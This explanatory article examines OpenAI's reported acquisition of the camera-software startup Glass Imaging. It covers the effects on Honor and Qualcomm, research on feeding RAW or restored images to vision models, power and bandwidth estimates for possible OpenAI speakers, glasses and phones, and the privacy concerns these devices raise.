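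OpenAI also had little reason to block phone makers, because it had no phone on sale in September and Honor's use of GlassAI in a mid-priced handset took no customers from it. The blocking explanation would become much more plausible if it emerged that another phone maker had bid for the company, or if OpenAI ended the licences without using the technology. A rival bid would also help explain why the valuation tripled.

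The evidence so far fits the first two readings better than this one, and shutting out competitors may have been only a side benefit. The first two are hard to separate in a company of 25 people, because the software depends on a lab procedure that Glass Imaging keeps secret, and the people who run that procedure are a large part of what makes the software valuable.

### What happens to Honor and Qualcomm

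The sale shouldn't affect Honor phones that people already own, because GlassAI runs on the phone and doesn't need Glass Imaging's servers. It could affect the next Honor phone, because OpenAI would have to prepare a new network for another manufacturer's camera. A licence normally survives a change of owner, but some contracts let one side withdraw after a sale, and the terms of Honor's licence are not public.

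OpenAI's purchase of Neptune is a discouraging precedent for Honor. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had used Neptune's tools for more than a year before the purchase and planned to keep them for itself, winding down access for others. If OpenAI does release a phone, it would have a similar motive to keep Glass Imaging's technology for itself, since it would otherwise be supplying a competitor with a selling point.

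On the other hand, continuing the licence might take OpenAI very little effort, because Glass Imaging had already automated most of the work. Licence fees and a steady supply of unfamiliar cameras to test the method on could be worth that effort, at least until OpenAI sells its own phone.

Qualcomm has less to lose, because it doesn't sell phones and worked with Glass Imaging partly to show what its chips could do. But the phone that OpenAI is reportedly developing uses a MediaTek chip. If that is right, the engineers who adapted GlassAI to Qualcomm's hardware will probably have to redo much of that work for MediaTek's, and they will have less time for Qualcomm.

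Glass Imaging's website was still online when the news came out. The Constantin article cited it on 15 September, when it listed the startup's investors and promised "DSLR quality to smartphones". If the company was trying to keep the purchase secret, it had good reason to leave the site unchanged, even if it had fully withdrawn from the market and had little use for the slogan.

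## What the technology could do in OpenAI's devices

When news of the purchase broke, OpenAI had not said what it wanted GlassAI for. Lin (林, 2026), in *OpenAI傳收購Glass Imaging，是在替AI裝置準備眼睛？*, thinks the best-supported explanation is that OpenAI wants better vision for its own devices, but adds that only product tests can show whether GlassAI's pictures help OpenAI's models recognise objects or text. Any account of its uses must therefore be inferred from how the software works and from experiments with other systems.

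A camera in such a device could take pictures for people to look at, which is what Honor uses GlassAI for, or supply images for an AI model to interpret. *OpenAI 买下iPhone 人像模式幕后功臣，要给AI 装上一双新眼睛* (Huxiu 虎嗅网, 2026) argues that accuracy matters more than beauty when the images are for AI, because an AI agent may act on what it reads. If software turns a blurred "5 mg" on a medicine box into a crisp "8 mg", nobody will mind in the background of a family photo, but an assistant that reads the wrong dose aloud could harm someone.

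### Why a good photo can be a poor input

Processing RAW data can't add information about the particular scene. It can only make the information already there easier to use, using what the software has learned about the lens and about scenes in general. In principle, a perfect vision model that had the lens measurements would do at least as well with the RAW data as with any picture made from them.

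Existing models learn mostly from finished photos, so they work best with similar images. But some of the steps that make a photo look good, such as noise reduction and tone mapping, destroy information a model could use. *ILLRAW* (2026) criticizes many methods for detecting objects in RAW data for imitating human vision without evidence that this is best for machines. *RAWild* (2026) cites 2017 work in which skipping most of the image signal processor's steps preserved recognition accuracy and reduced the sensor's power use.

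Many vision models also shrink large pictures before processing them. Shrinking a picture from 12 megapixels to one averages every twelve pixels into one, which can cut random noise to about 29% of its original level and hides a blur two or three pixels wide. It also discards most of the fine detail that GlassAI is good at recovering. GlassAI would therefore help most when the device crops the picture to a distant sign or small label and gives the model that crop at full resolution.

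### Does restoration help a model?

In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Xing, Guo and colleagues damaged pictures in five ways, repaired them with general restoration networks and gave the different versions to three models that answer questions about images. The strongest model, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, scored 77.9 on questions about text in undamaged photos. Motion blur reduced this to 61.4, and restoration raised it to 70.3, recovering a little over half of the loss. Restoration recovered about 30% of the loss from added noise and none of the loss from defocus blur, where the score stayed at about 54.

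That result is limited evidence against GlassAI, because the restoration network lacked the RAW data and the blur measurement that GlassAI has. It is still relevant because defocus resembles lens blur more than the other kinds of damage do.

Restoration sometimes lowered the scores. On maths questions with figures, the same model scored 56.6 with motion blur and 48.6 after restoration. On the picture questions of a science test, it scored exactly zero for all five kinds of restored picture but above 75 for every damaged version. A fault in running or marking the test is more likely to explain the zeros than the pictures themselves, so these losses need checking.

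*UniISP* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared image processors for object detection, in which software finds and labels things in a picture. The team works at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, which needs camera images for both drivers and driving software. The table gives mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as the detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The last column comes from a larger detector and different photos, so its figures aren't comparable with the others.

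| Processing before detection | Daylight | Simulated darkness | Real low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's own processor | 88.3 | – | 58.4 |
| Demosaicing only | 87.7 | 80.3 | 58.5 |
| UniISP, trained for pictures only | 88.7 | 79.2 | 55.8 |
| UniISP, trained with the detector | 89.0 | 83.7 | 62.4 |
| The same, with a direct link to the detector | 89.1 | 85.2 | 63.9 |

In daylight the choice of processor hardly mattered. In the dark, the processor trained only to make attractive pictures did worse than plain demosaicing, but when trained with the detector it did better than demosaicing. The direct link, which passes some of the processor's internal values to the detector, improved results further.

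These results probably exaggerate the conflict between attractive and useful pictures. The picture-only version was trained on RAW data from a Huawei phone, but the test photos came from Nikon and Canon cameras. The joint training used the test cameras and dark scenes. GlassAI is trained for one camera and for low light, so it would avoid much of that mismatch. A fairer test would train a picture-only network on data from the test cameras.

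*Allegory of the Cave* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested question answering about images. The team converted RAW data into a linear colour image and adapted Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models to it with 150,000 questions and answers. An AI judge accepted 82.66% of the largest model's answers to 2,183 test questions, compared with 78.84% when the same model was trained on ordinary pictures of the same scenes. In one example, the model misread the name on a lit shop sign at night in the ordinary picture but read it correctly in the linear image. When the team put two RAW images through a simple conversion to ordinary pictures, 5.79% and 3.20% of the pixels reached maximum brightness and lost their detail. The losses were concentrated on lit lettering.

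RAW data alone accounted for little, if any, of the improvement. The smallest model scored 74.16% with ordinary pictures and 74.48% with linear images, a difference that could easily be chance. It reached 77.99% only after the team added the camera's settings and, above all, better training answers. To produce those answers, the team made several pictures from each RAW file at different exposures, had software answer questions about each one and combined the results. The better answers raised the score on low-light questions from 55.49% to 67.08%. The model with ordinary pictures was apparently trained on the same answers, so answers about detail in shadows may help only a model whose input still contains that detail.

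GlassAI's output is normally linear too. OpenAI could give a model the linear version and apply colours and tones only to the copy that people see. No one has published a test of this with GlassAI.

OpenAI could also leave the images as they are and adapt the model. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, but they repaired features (the numbers a vision network calculates from a picture) rather than the picture itself. Retraining the connection between the vision network and the language model raised the score in 33 of 36 combinations of model and test. With a retrained connection in both cases, repairing the features first gave a higher score than leaving them alone in only 10 of the 36 combinations.

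Many of these differences were less than one point, and the experimental systems scored only about 7 to 11 on reading text, so the study provides little evidence about reading signs and labels. The repair also came after the vision network, which may already have lost fine detail, whereas GlassAI processes images before they reach such a network. Still, the result suggests that restored images may add little once a model has learned to handle poor ones.

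### Training the camera and the model together

OpenAI controls its own models, so it can train the image network to reduce a vision model's errors, which a supplier of camera software usually can't do. A training program could pass RAW data through the image network, give the result to the vision model and compare the model's answer with the correct one. It could then work backwards from the error to adjust the image network, as Glass Imaging's tool does when it designs a lens and a network together. The vision model could stay fixed, which would take much less computation than retraining it.

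A network trained only for correct answers may produce pictures that look strange or that people can't view properly. Li, Cheng and colleagues therefore scored both jobs:

total error = λ × picture error + (1 − λ) × detection error,

where λ is the detection error divided by the sum of the two errors, using averages over recent rounds. If the picture error is 0.3 and the detection error is 0.9, λ is 0.75. The two parts are then 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225 and 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The formula keeps them about equal, so training doesn't neglect one job merely because its error is a smaller number.

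Training can also include the hardware. *JOCA* (2025) jointly optimises a camera, its exposure software and a recognition model, and *Learning to Sense for Driving* (2025) does much the same for a car camera's optics, sensor and model. Glass Imaging already has a fast lens simulator, so its engineers could replace the score for picture quality with a score for a model's answers.

OpenAI replaces its models often and can update the image network to match with a software update, but a lens stays in the device for years, so a lens that records as much detail as possible is safer than one tuned to a particular model. Joint training also makes invented detail harder to notice. The image network might learn to draw a letter in whatever way leads the model to the right answer in training, even if the camera barely recorded the letter.

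### A speaker in a dim room

If OpenAI's speaker is about 25 mm thick, as reported, it has more room for a lens than a phone does, so the bigger problem is a lack of light. Attar told CXOTalk that even a normal house with the lights on counts as low light for a phone camera. A living room at 100 lux gets a hundredth of the light of an overcast day at 10,000 lux, so pictures taken there with the same exposure would be about ten times as noisy.

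Attar said that noise and lens blur matter about equally indoors. At around 0.1 lux, which is nearly dark, noise matters more, and he said that even one megapixel of usable detail would be a good result from a 12-megapixel camera.

A speaker on a shelf can use longer exposures than a hand-held phone, but people who move will still blur. Suppose its camera captures a width of 4.2 m at a distance of 3 m, with 4,000 pixels across the picture, so that each pixel covers about 1 mm. A hand moving at 1 m per second travels 33 mm in a thirtieth of a second and blurs across about 32 pixels. Glass Imaging can't measure that blur in its lab in advance because it differs in every picture. An exposure of 1/240 second would reduce the blur to about 4 pixels but collect only an eighth of the light, making the picture noisier. GlassAI could make the short exposure practical by removing the extra noise, if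 its good low-light results in simulation carry over to a real camera.

Reading small print requires more pixels as well as less noise. A letter 5 mm tall would cover fewer than 5 pixels at 3 m, probably too few to read reliably. At 1 m it would cover about 14 pixels, and at that size better processing could determine whether the model reads it correctly.

Delay shouldn't be a problem for single pictures. A chip that can process 12 megapixels in half a second, as Attar claimed for the iPhone, would need about 40 milliseconds for a one-megapixel crop. Power is more of a problem in constant use. Processing a 12-megapixel picture would take about 2.2 joules, based on the published figure of 0.9 trillion multiply-accumulates per megapixel and assuming a chip that performs 5 trillion per joule. One picture per second would therefore draw about 2.2 watts, which is fine for a plugged-in device but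 would drain a small battery quickly.

The speaker could instead process its camera feed with a much smaller network and run GlassAI only when the model needs detail. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a model that first checks whether an image is good enough to answer the question, and restores it only if damage hides something important. Because that model generates the restored image, it could add details that weren't in the scene. GlassAI would probably be a safer way to do the restoration.

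Some image processors could watch a device's surroundings with less computation. RAW-Adapter, which was designed for recognition, needs roughly a hundredth of GlassAI's computation per megapixel, based on figures in *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025), a paper by other researchers. It still took 158 milliseconds to process a 4K image in that paper's test. *Dark-ISP* (2025) describes another lightweight design, for detecting objects in the dark.

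### Glasses and other wearables

OpenAI may never make glasses. UploadVR's *OpenAI Reportedly Considering Making ChatGPT Glasses* contrasts the reports about glasses with Altman's remark outside a conference in July 2025, "I don't like smart glasses". *Looks Like Smart Glasses Are a 'No' for OpenAI* (Pero, 2026) reports that, in an interview published on 1 September 2026, he said he found it "very uncomfortable" to talk to people wearing a camera and a light. But according to the Chinese news site ifeng, he also said in that interview that some devices belong on a desk, some in a pocket and some on the body, and that OpenAI would release them over time. OpenAI could therefore still put a camera in a pin, earphones or another device.

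Any of these would have a smaller lens and battery than a phone, and less surface to shed heat. A neural network could remove much of the blur from a simple, thin lens and much of the noise from a small sensor. It couldn't recover detail that diffraction had erased, and it would still have to handle blur from the wearer's movements.

A battery of 0.6 watt-hours, a plausible size for the arm of a pair of glasses, stores about 2,160 joules. With the same assumed chip, GlassAI would drain it after processing 1,000 pictures of 12 megapixels, which would take about 17 minutes at one picture per second. With one-megapixel pictures at the same rate, the battery would last about 3 hours and 20 minutes. Both estimates exclude the power used by other parts, such as the sensor, radio and sound.

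The glasses could send RAW data to a phone for processing, but the files are large. One 12-megapixel frame at 10 bits per pixel contains 120 megabits. Sending it takes a minute over a 2-megabit-per-second Bluetooth link or 1.2 seconds over Wi-Fi at 100 megabits per second, and a burst of eight frames takes eight times as long. Cutting each value to 4 bits would save 60% of the data. *RAWDet-7* (Fatima, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) provides about 25,000 training and 7,600 test images for measuring how well object detection and description work at 4, 6 and 8 bits. For many requests, a wearable could send a small finished picture and use GlassAI only when the wearer asks about something far away or hard to read.

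### A phone

GlassAI's clearest use is in a phone, because it already runs on phones and would serve both photography and an AI agent there. Buyers would compare the phone's photos with those from an iPhone or a Pixel, and the agent would use the same camera to answer questions. Lin gives the example of a repair in which the owner shows the agent a part and an error message instead of describing them.

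A thin case limits the size of the lens and sensor. With GlassAI, OpenAI could crop the main camera's image for moderate zoom, as Honor does, and save the space and cost of a telephoto lens. Attar, who was selling the software, told CXOTalk that it cost about a tenth as much as matching its improvement with better hardware, which would add several tens of dollars per phone. At long range, reviewers of Honor's camera still preferred a telephoto lens.

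Single photos would take little energy. A hundred 12-megapixel pictures would use about 0.3% of a 19 watt-hour phone battery, which stores about 68,000 joules. Half a second of processing would also be short compared with the time an AI agent may need to plan a task.

Running the still-picture network on live 4K video at 30 frames per second would draw about 45 watts on the assumed chip, far more than a phone can shed as heat. But an agent rarely needs video of that quality. Two one-megapixel pictures per second would be enough to follow someone through a recipe, though not a ball game, and processing them would draw about 0.36 watts.

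### A camera hidden behind a screen

Aggarwal's March 2026 slides include a test with the selfie camera of the Xiaomi Mix 4, which sits under the phone's display. Light reaches the camera through gaps between the display's pixels and wiring. The pixels and wiring block some of the light, which makes the picture noisier. Diffraction at the gaps spreads the rest, which puts halos around bright lamps and can make the whole picture look hazy.

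The slides show three pairs of pictures, with and without GlassAI, but no measurements, and they have only a placeholder for the light sensitivity. The company chose the pictures. They are reasonable evidence that GlassAI can adapt to a camera with something in front of it, but not of how accurately it restores a face.

One advantage of the method here is that the display's pattern doesn't change and engineers can measure its effect in the lab. But a regular pattern of gaps can remove nearly all contrast at certain levels of detail, and no processing can reliably restore it. A lamp's halo may also spread beyond the 150 to 200 pixels that the published network uses to compute each output pixel, and the network then couldn't identify the lamp as the source of the haze.

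OpenAI might want to hide a camera in its speaker to preserve the speaker's look. Solid metal would block the light, but a dark window or perhaps a patch of tiny holes could work. A plain window would blur the picture far less than a display does. In a dim room, a window that let through 20% of the light would increase the noise in each pixel, relative to the signal, by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. GlassAI could compensate for some of that. There is no report that OpenAI plans a hidden camera, which would make it harder for visitors to know that they were being filmed.

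### Privacy

Software that helps a model read a label in poor light also helps it recognise a face or read a letter left on the table. If processing lets a camera capture details half the size, the model can recognise the same person from twice as far away. Outdoors, that quadruples the area around the wearer in which it can recognise strangers.

Running GlassAI on the device protects privacy only in part. The RAW data don't have to leave the device, and the pictures could stay there too if the AI model also ran on it. But OpenAI's most capable models run in data centres, so a speaker would probably upload at least some pictures after GlassAI had made them clearer. Lin points out that processing on the device doesn't settle whether the company uploads images, how long it keeps them or whether the owner can turn the camera off.

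Images tuned for a model could still reveal private details even if people find them hard to view, because someone with enough examples could train another network to turn them back into ordinary pictures. A device would protect privacy better by sending less, for instance by cropping a picture to the object in question or blurring faces before the upload. A physical shutter would protect people even if the software failed.

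Regulators have raised privacy concerns about both camera glasses and home cameras. In September 2021, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which shared its concerns with Italy's regulator, questioned whether the small recording light on Facebook's first Ray-Ban glasses gave people enough notice. In May 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. Processing pictures on the device would not have given people better notice that the glasses were recording, and it would have helped protect Ring's customers only if their videos had stayed on the device.

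The public is divided over smart glasses with cameras. EssilorLuxottica, the company behind Ray-Ban, said it sold more than 7 million AI glasses in 2025, according to ifeng's summary of a Business Insider report from September 2026. The same report said that some venues planned to ban smart glasses, and that Meta had responded with a publicity campaign. Instagram, which Meta owns, promised to act against harassing videos filmed secretly with the glasses, but Business Insider found that it had not fully done so.

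Altman's discomfort suggests he understands the second group's position, at least with glasses. A camera in a living room raises a similar question for guests, children and cleaners. OpenAI has not said publicly what its speaker would record, what it would upload or how visitors could refuse.

### What Meta, Apple and Google do

Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, the most established camera device made for an AI assistant, already take photos for the wearer and supply images to the assistant. Pero lists Samsung and Amazon as other companies interested in smart glasses, with Apple as a possibility. Olivier (2026), in *Le patron d'OpenAI n'aime pas les lunettes connectées*, adds Google.

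Apple has offered Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera is pointing at, on the iPhone since 2024. Google's Gemini assistant can do the same with live video on a phone, and since 2025 it can also describe recordings from Google's Nest home cameras. Google makes the Pixel phone, its processor, its camera software and the Gemini model, so it can already train a camera and a model together, while OpenAI is still assembling the technology it needs to do so.
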